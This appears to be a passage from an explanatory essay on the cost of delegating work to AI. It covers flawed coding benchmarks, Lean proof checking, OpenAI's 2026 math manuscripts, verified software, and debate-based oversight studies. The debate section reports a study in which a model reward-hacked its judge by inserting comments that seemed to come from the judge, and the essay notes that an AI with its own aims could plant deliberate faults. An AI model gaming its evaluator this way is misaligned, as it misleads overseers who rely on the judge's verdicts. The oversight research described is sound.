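Users learned more about the Rust version by running it. Anthropic put it into Claude Code in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed that it was running there, apparently on millions of devices. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, ran it in programs that pause for long periods and then have to respond immediately. Prisma says this tests Bun in ways that benchmarks never will. The first stable release came on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and over six weeks later than Sumner had promised. It also contained many new features, so we can't tell how much of that time went into checking the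 translation.

### Tests that reject good work

Sometimes the tests are flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems in open-source software. An AI model is given a description of the problem and the existing code, and its fix must pass tests that the model hasn't seen. Three experts checked every problem for fairness before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

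In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too strict. One problem involved changing a diagram-drawing tool to show extra information about a program. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem but gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description never mentioned. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests also checked whether two others were fixed.

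The known flawed problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 problems, but it is probably well below 59%, because models are more likely to fail when a test is unfair.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15–24% of the tasks couldn't be solved, in some cases because the tests required exact class names.

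Programmers had written these tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, so the tests could rely on details that everyone involved already knew. They became faulty when someone used them to judge other people's solutions. Parnas criticised his own index program for a similar mistake. He had specified the order in which one part must list the rotated lines, which ruled out some good designs even though the other parts didn't need that order. Bun's tests were better suited to judging a rewrite because they use Bun from the outside and don't depend on the names of its internal functions.

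Tests can also be too lenient. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, where an incomplete fix could pass. A model can also pass a test partly by recalling what the programmers did. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

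## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to check, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case. Programs called proof assistants can check a proof if its author writes it in a precise enough language. OpenAI has used one, Lean, to certify many of its models' mathematical results. A person who can't follow a proof can still use Lean to confirm that it is valid, but she has to understand what it proves, and that can take a good deal of expertise.

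### How Lean works

A Lean user first states a theorem in a formal language in which every term has an exact definition, usually from a library that mathematicians have built up over years. A person or an AI system may then find the proof by any method, including guesswork, because Lean breaks the finished proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if any step breaks them. Experts can examine the kernel closely because it is small, and they don't have to trust the much larger software that helps people find proofs. Checking a proof is usually far quicker than finding one, as with the exam timetables that illustrated the class NP.

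Lean lets users leave gaps in a proof. They can write the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing step, or add axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A client who knows the command that lists a proof's axioms can check for both, since the list also shows any use of "sorry".

With those precautions, it matters little who did the work. The description of one project on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, calls mathematics in Lean a domain where "you don't have to trust the worker". The project had no managers and collected 2,349 verified proofs in under two weeks from eight people and an unknown number of AI agents.

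In the cost model, once the statement is fixed, the chance *u* of an unnoticed error in the proof falls close to zero, and checking the proof takes mostly computer time. The knowledge share *f* shrinks to what the principal needs to understand the statement, which varies enormously from one statement to another. A schoolchild can understand the mathematician Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. One of OpenAI's recent results is a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a statement that even a mathematician from another field might need months of study to understand.

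### One wrong symbol

Someone who understands the question may still get the formal statement wrong. Twin primes are prime numbers that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. According to the twin prime conjecture, there are infinitely many of them, so that however large a number *n* one picks, there is a pair beyond it. Here are two attempts to write this for Lean, slightly simplified:

∀ n, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)

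∀ n, ∃ p, p > n → Prime p ∧ Prime (p + 2)

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The upper line is the conjecture that for every *n*, there is a larger *p* that begins a pair of twin primes. The lower line has an arrow in place of the first "and", so it requires only a *p* that begins such a pair *if* *p* is larger than *n*. Any *p* equal to *n* meets this requirement, because it isn't larger than *n*, and in logic an "if … then" statement is true whenever the "if" part is false. An AI could prove the lower line in a moment, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would have nothing to do with twin primes.

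The principal can catch this mistake without knowing number theory, as long as she can read logical symbols. She could also ask the AI to prove an absurd variant, in which *p* has to be both even and odd instead of prime. With the arrow in place, Lean would accept that proof too, which would show that the form of the statement is wrong. Or she could have two people write the statement separately and ask the AI to prove that their versions are equivalent. To prove the two lines above equivalent, the AI would have to prove the twin prime conjecture, so its failure would be a warning. But this check wouldn't help if both people had made the same mistake, and somebody has to think of doing it.

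Such mistakes are common even in sets of problems that researchers use to test AI. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) examined a widely used collection of competition problems written in both English and Lean, and found that the two versions didn't match for more than half of the problems. The researchers also had AI systems translate each problem from English into Lean and prove it, and gave credit only if the proof was of the original problem. The best combination of systems succeeded about 36% of the time. Earlier papers had reported success rates of 97% for translation and 69% for proof, which would give about 67% overall if the errors were independent. After the researchers corrected the collection, the best result rose to 70%, so much of the shortfall came from the collection rather than the AI. These systems are now old, and competition problems are much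 easier to state than research problems, so the figures are a poor guide to how often today's models change the meaning of a theorem.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an unreleased model to which OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems.

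About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts on 372 math problems have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That is about 156 results if each problem has one main result. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and conceded that some of the results without Lean proofs might be flawed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that about half of the results lacked full verification.

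Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. A proof assistant would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and others to clarify hypotheses. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the problems. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up just over 2% of the total, but too few people had had time to read the rest for this figure to indicate the true error rate.

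Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Someone has to read the manuscripts for those, and many are hard to read. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told Scientific American that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical, and said the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and said a journal editor would have thrown it "straight into the bin".

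Experts usually have good reason to judge unsolicited proofs this way, because people who write incomprehensibly about famous problems are usually wrong. But an AI's proof may be incomprehensible and still correct, so style is a poor guide. Another AI's opinion isn't decisive either, because that AI can also be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination" when the mathematician who wrote the ACS article asked about it. A Lean proof avoids both problems if the formal statement is the right one.

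OpenAI had taken more care with a smaller release in August. That 249-page document contained ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The company noze says it has no standing to judge the results and comments only on how OpenAI guarantees them. To confirm that Lean checked the right claims, an expert would need to read the formal statements and their definitions, which is much less work than following 249 pages of argument.

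### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

A Lean proof may not show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one of their examples, a user asks ChatGPT to write out in Lean a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, while the original equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result, so the theorem has a valid proof but the user's own argument is still wrong.

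Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. In September 2026, the company announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. One intermediate result in the paper limits how sharply a certain function can vary. In the paper, controlling a given number of that function's derivatives (its rates of change) requires controlling four more derivatives of another function. The closest results in the Lean code require five more, so they are weaker. The two proofs also use different arguments at this point, and in another place both the bound and the argument for it differ.

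ChatGPT found the missing derivative in under three and a half minutes, but the researchers had told it which intermediate result worried them. Picking that result from a 166-page paper presumably took some expertise.

The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the main claim. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which would rule out a translator that is always faithful. Their argument covers every possible text, so it doesn't show how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary papers.

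How much a mismatch matters depends on what the principal wanted. Someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the Lean proof, if the final statement is right. A mathematician who wants to use the intermediate result in her own work has to check that part of the paper first. Many mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, and Lean can't check whether a proof gives them that understanding. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University believes the Navier–Stokes proof but says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands.

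### Knowing what is worth proving

Lean accepts a valid proof whether it shows that 2 + 2 = 4 or settles a famous conjecture. Someone therefore has to choose the theorems, which takes more expertise than reading them. The 2,349 proofs in the project on Reservoir may include important discoveries or nothing of interest, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

A principal can avoid the difficulty by choosing a problem that others have already stated and consider important. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Nobody at OpenAI had to invent the question or persuade mathematicians that it mattered. The Clay Mathematics Institute had even offered a million dollars for solving the Navier–Stokes problem. In the cost model, the hours *S* that the principal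 spends specifying such a problem are close to zero, because other people did that work long ago. Bun's developers similarly benefited from Node's tests.

Even when a problem is ready-made, the person delegating it needs to know whether anyone has already solved it. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that "open" on the site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions that he had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't produced new ones.

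The August results led to a similar dispute. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Formalisation can't settle such disputes because it doesn't establish that a result is new or important (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). A principal who wants a new theorem has to search the literature or pay someone who knows it.

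OpenAI's model may have posed some of the October problems itself. Several mathematicians suggested this because some questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, Infobae reports. The company told the magazine that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. But it hasn't released the prompts, and Sutherland treats the claim as unverified. If the claim is true, OpenAI spent very little time specifying each problem. However, a short prompt might still contain a carefully chosen question, so outsiders can't tell how much expertise went into it.

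Readers then have to judge importance themselves, and they already have more AI-assisted mathematics to read. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help experts judge how hard the solved ones were.

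### Software with a proof

Programmers can use proof assistants too. They write a formal specification of what a program should do, then prove that the program does it for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do with the computer's memory and processor. Its proof used Isabelle, a proof assistant older than Lean. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gives the following figures.

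| | Length | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 4,900 lines | about 4 person-months |
| Program in C | 8,700 lines | about 2.2 person-years, including a prototype |
| Proof | about 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years, including new tools and libraries |

Stating exactly what software should do can take a lot of text. The seL4 specification is more than half as long as the program, but writing it took under 2% of the total labour. That figure leaves out some of the effort of deciding what seL4 should do, because the team worked out much of the design while building the prototype. Even if all the work on the prototype is counted as specification, the proof took most of the labour.

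The proof is also the part that a principal can most safely leave to an AI, because the proof assistant checks it. If AI wrote both the program and the proof of something like seL4, it would replace far more hours of expert labour, *H*, than the specification took. Delegating such projects may therefore be worthwhile even if a good specification takes near-expertise, and only experts could have written those 4,900 lines.

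A proof also doesn't cover whatever the specification omits or takes for granted. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. It showed that the program did what the specification required, but not that the specification made the system secure. Researchers later proved separately that seL4 prevents programs from changing data they have no right to change. Such a theorem is much shorter than the specification, so people can use it to judge more easily whether the specification is any good.

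AI has become better at writing programs together with their proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications in three languages. The models produced a verified program for 82% of those in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, but only 27% of those in Lean. Adding a description in ordinary English made no significant difference, as one would expect if the formal specification already contained everything the models needed. Success on an older set of Dafny tasks had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

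Those models started with a specification. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, also asked models to write one from a description in English. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model they tested, wrote a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict for 51.0% of the tasks, and wrote correct code for 61.4%. It proved its code correct only 3.6% of the time. Models that prove research theorems in Lean have since far exceeded that last figure, and they are probably better at writing specifications too. But the researchers could measure a specification's quality only because they had reference versions to compare it with, which a principal who asks an AI for a specification usually lacks.

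Suppose the shop owner wants proof that her stock program will never sell more than she has. The AI writes the requirement as "stock − sold ≥ 0", which looks right. But if both quantities are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. The requirement is then true whatever the program does, and the AI can prove it for a program that sells five boxes when she has only three. The correct requirement is "sold ≤ stock".

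Asking the AI for examples of what its specification allows would be easier for her than learning how Lean handles subtraction. If one example showed the program accepting an order for five boxes with three in stock, she would object at once, because she knows her shop. An AI that offered such examples unprompted would help her specify what she wants in a form she could judge. But the examples would help only with situations that somebody had thought to include. If neither she nor the AI had thought about boxes that arrive damaged, the program could count them as stock, sell them and still have a valid proof.

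## Chess engines, debate and the effect of a widening capability gap

The shop owner's program could sell damaged boxes because nobody had thought to mention them. Chess has no such gaps, because the rules define the legal moves and what counts as a win, a loss or a draw. A beginner who asks a chess engine (a program that analyses positions) for the best move therefore specifies the task completely, even if she knows nothing about strategy. The knowledge share *f* is close to zero, because she only has to learn how to enter the position.

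A beginner can benefit from a chess engine's advice no matter how far the engine surpasses her. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in 1997, and engines have since left human players far behind. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players, a player rated *d* points below her opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game on average, counting a draw as half a point. With a gap of 400 points, that is one point in 11 games. With a gap of 2,000, roughly the gap between a club player and the best engines, it is one point in about 100,000 games. The beginner can't follow the reasons for such an engine's moves, but she can judge from the results of her games whether they were good. Each improvement in the engine therefore makes its advice more valuable without requiring more skill from her.

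Even this request contains the assumption that the opponent will also play well. In a losing position, an engine will often recommend the move that delays defeat longest, but a beginner playing another beginner might do better to set a trap.

Suppose she asks instead which openings suit her. An opening is the first dozen or so moves of a game, which players study in advance. Engines rate many openings as almost equal, so their ratings hardly help her choose. But one opening may require her to memorise 20 moves and lose her the game if she forgets one, while another may rest on a few simple ideas and lead to slow games that bore her. The right choice depends on how much time she has to study, what kind of game she enjoys and what her opponents usually play. She may not know that she should mention these things, or that some of the openings exist. A human trainer would ask her or look through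 her games, whereas making the engine 500 points stronger would not help.

The capability gap, the difference between the AI's and the principal's ability at the task, can therefore grow without making the task any easier to specify.

### Four effects of a wider gap

Most tasks lie somewhere between these two requests, and a more capable AI changes the effort of delegating them in several ways. The most obvious is that it has better methods. It succeeds more often, which raises *p*, and needs fewer attempts, so the principal spends less time specifying and checking (*S* and *E*).

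The AI may also get better at guessing what people want, and at asking about what it can't guess, which lowers *f*. This doesn't happen automatically, since agents running on 2026 models still rarely asked about missing constraints.

Meanwhile, the principal knows about a shrinking share of the tasks she could delegate. The shop owner wants a program to count her stock because she has seen one in another shop. If an AI could also predict next month's sales and place the orders, that would be worth nothing to her until she heard of it. The cost model leaves out this loss because it covers only delegated tasks, but the loss keeps *n* lower than it could be. The AI could suggest the idea, but then she would have to judge whether it was a good one.

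Finally, Jiang and Dong worry that failures become less visible as models get stronger, and Wentworth expects the dangerous failures to be the ones people don't notice. In the cost model, the chance *u* of a hidden failure is the share of results with a fault multiplied by the share of faults that the principal misses. A more capable AI should produce fewer faulty results, but the remaining faults may be subtler.

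The shop owner's case shows that delegation can either save or lose time. If she wants ten programs and needs a fifth as much learning as a programmer, delegation saves her 64 hours on each program, as long as nothing goes wrong. Suppose a stronger AI asks better questions, so that she needs only a tenth as much, and cuts specifying and checking from eight hours to five. Both figures include getting visible faults corrected. Each hidden fault eventually takes her 1,000 hours to deal with, perhaps because her customers' card details leak. All the new figures are invented.

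| | Weaker AI | Stronger AI, faults somewhat harder to see | Stronger AI, faults much harder to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours saved per program before hidden faults | 64 | 71 | 71 |
| Programs with a fault | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Faults she misses | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of a hidden fault (*u*) | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Average hours lost to hidden faults | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Hours saved per program | 44 | 51 | 31 |

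The stronger AI makes half as many faulty programs in both cases. She is better off with it if she misses 40% of the faults and worse off if she misses 80%, and she breaks even at 54%.

This effect is limited because she can't miss more than all of the faults. Once fewer than 2.7% of the stronger AI's programs have a fault, she is better off with it even if she never catches one. The danger is therefore greatest when an AI's mistakes already look right but are still fairly common. She could still be worse off with the stronger AI if each fault does more damage, for example because she starts trusting it with her payroll, or if it has aims of its own, since deliberate faults need not become rarer as it improves.

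### Judges who could not read the story

Researchers have tested how well people and weaker AI models can judge the claims of stronger models. One method is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge has to follow the objections but doesn't have to think of them.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters argued for three rounds, writing up to 150 words per turn, and a tool marked the quotations that matched the story. For comparison, a single model, the consultant, argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and replied to questions.

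| Judges' accuracy | No help | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the debaters were, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model preferred. As the debaters became more persuasive, model judges grew more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. But with a lone consultant, judges grew less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive.

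In these experiments, better arguments helped the judge when two models competed but harmed her when she heard only one. Most people who delegate hear only one model, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the consultant's judge. The comparison probably exaggerates the danger, though, because nobody tells an ordinary assistant to defend a wrong answer half the time.

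The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked only the text, and the quotation tool gave them passages from it that they could trust. A patient listening to two chatbots argue about her headache would have no such tool, and might not understand the evidence even if she had one.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how a judge's success depends on the abilities of both the judge and the debaters. They gave models separate Elo ratings as judges and as debaters, then compared these with the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at winning against a judge. Results were similar on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth,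 general ability made little difference in either role. Each set had only 20 questions.

If this pattern holds, a judge does about as well as before when the gap widens because the debaters have improved, but worse when it widens because she knows less. This is less encouraging than Khan and colleagues' finding that better debaters help the judge.

Engels and colleagues also calculated how often a chain of judges would succeed. In a chain, a trusted model judges a slightly stronger one, which then judges a stronger one still, and every step has to succeed. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain would succeed an estimated 51.7% of the time in the debate game. A judge who tossed a coin between two debaters would be right 50% of the time. The 51.7% estimate is an extrapolation, because the models in the study covered a range of only 274 points.

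### Newer tests without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who lacked knowledge of the subject, rather than access to a text. They asked members of the public about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before they read a debate to 57.6% afterwards, whereas a lone consultant did not help.

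The gain is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started below the 50% that guessing would give, and about half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about their topic. If the debates had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen by about nine points. With roughly 100 people in each group, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing either. But debate probably does help somewhat, since accuracy rose from 52% to 63% in another group, who read debates before discussing them with one another. The benefit is still much smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study, presumably because these judges had no verified quotations.

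Debate helped some AI judges and harmed others. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), offers an explanation for such differences. Judges assessed a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, sometimes with a critic's opinion. In three of five model pairings, the critic improved the judge's verdicts, mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong answers. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, which means a lower *u* in the cost model. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument did not improve the verdicts.

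A principal with a critic therefore needs to know less. She no longer has to think of the right question, but she must still be able to check the answer. In the exercise on predicting which employees would leave, a critic could have told the novices that their label was circular, and they could then have confirmed this by looking at how the agent had made the label.

All these studies tested finished models, but the gap can also widen while a model is learning from a judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge. The model started slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. When nobody criticised its solutions, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned tricks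 such as inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

This is direct evidence that faults can become harder for a fixed judge to detect as a model improves, at least when the model learns from that judge's approval. The tricks misled a weaker judge sooner. Training the model to criticise solutions as well as write them largely prevented the decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the model learned from an answer key. Adding a round in which the model replied to the criticism partly made up for a weaker judge.

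The researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because otherwise it won almost every time through length. They also tested only mathematics problems whose answers they could look up. Kenton and colleagues say that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to detect in subjective work.

The best way to help a judge may depend on how weak the judge is. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of debating it. With this method, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. People who delegate work to AI can't yet count on such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

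### Choosing which decisions to hand over

A principal who can't judge every result can still limit which decisions she hands over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) works out when handing over a decision is rational.

Herrmann and colleagues prove that it is rational for her to let an AI make every decision she might face only if she and the AI agree almost completely. Whenever she would prefer one option to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and wants, the AI must prefer it too. If she would choose A and the AI would choose B, she could face a choice between A and B that matters only when the AI has those beliefs and wants. She would do better to make that choice herself, so she shouldn't hand over every decision. The AI's superior knowledge doesn't change this, because her preference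 for A already takes that knowledge into account.

The proof assumes that the possible decisions are varied enough to include such a choice. If Alice hands over only certain kinds of decision, the AI's knowledge can outweigh a difference in values. In one of the paper's examples, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to contain −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides, but he weighs each amount by its square root, so a loss of $400 matters only twice as much to him as a gain of $100.

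If Bob shared Alice's values, he would open the box only after ruling out the loss, and would earn her $29.17 on average. With his own values, he also opens it after ruling out the $25, although the remaining amounts average −$25. This reduces her average gain by $6.25, to about $22.92. Herrmann and colleagues add a $50 fee for Bob and conclude that she should still delegate, but the fee is more than twice what he earns her. Their general point still holds, since she would gain from delegating if the fee were below about $22.92.

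A capable agent may also have access to better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and values, but she can choose among three boxes, while he can choose among those and two more. Opening only the right boxes is worth 0.67 on average for Alice and 1.90 for Bob.

As AI systems gain accuracy and reach, more decisions may therefore be worth delegating to them, even if the systems' values stay the same. But greater reach can also bring worse options, including some the principal never thought to forbid. To choose which decisions to delegate, she also has to estimate how accurate the AI is on each kind of decision and where its aims differ from hers. These estimates are given in the model, but someone who can't judge the AI's results will find them hard to make.

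### When the principal's own skill declines

The gap also widens if the principal knows less than she would have without AI. Based on Engels and colleagues' results, knowing less may harm her judgement more than progress in AI does.

In the trial of coding skills mentioned earlier, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 mostly junior software developers who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant while working on two short tasks with the library. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the others. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

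Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left the coding or debugging to it generally scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may have learned more because they were more curious.

The trial is more relevant to checking than to the rest of a specification. A developer who has learned little about Trio still knows what her program is for and how fast it has to run. But she is less able to see why it fails, and the two groups differed most on debugging questions. In the cost model, she would miss more faults, so *u* would rise. She might also leave out acceptance criteria that someone familiar with the library's usual failures would include.

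The trial measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, so it doesn't show whether experts lose what they already know, as Hart-Smith feared they would at Boeing. If knowledge does fade without practice, how much that matters depends heavily on *f*. Suppose the shop owner orders two programs a year for five years, and each year has to relearn a quarter of what she needs to know.

| | She needs a fifth of a programmer's learning | She needs four fifths |
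|---|---|---|
| Learning needed | 80 hours | 320 hours |
| Relearning per year | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| Saving per program before relearning | 64 hours | 40 hours |
| Relearning per program | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Saving per program | 54 hours | 0 hours |

Someone who wrote the programs herself would stay in practice without setting time aside. Loss of skill therefore does the most damage where the second premise of the argument against delegation is closest to true. An organisation can divide the practice time among several people, but it has to choose to set that time aside. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts expertise as part of a company's capacity to oversee AI research, and warns that companies may neglect oversight to save time or money.

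Chess players haven't had to make that choice. Tournaments forbid them to consult engines during a game, so they practise whenever they compete. An employer could similarly have its engineers do some work without AI, but its accounts would show the cost of the extra hours and not the skill they preserved.
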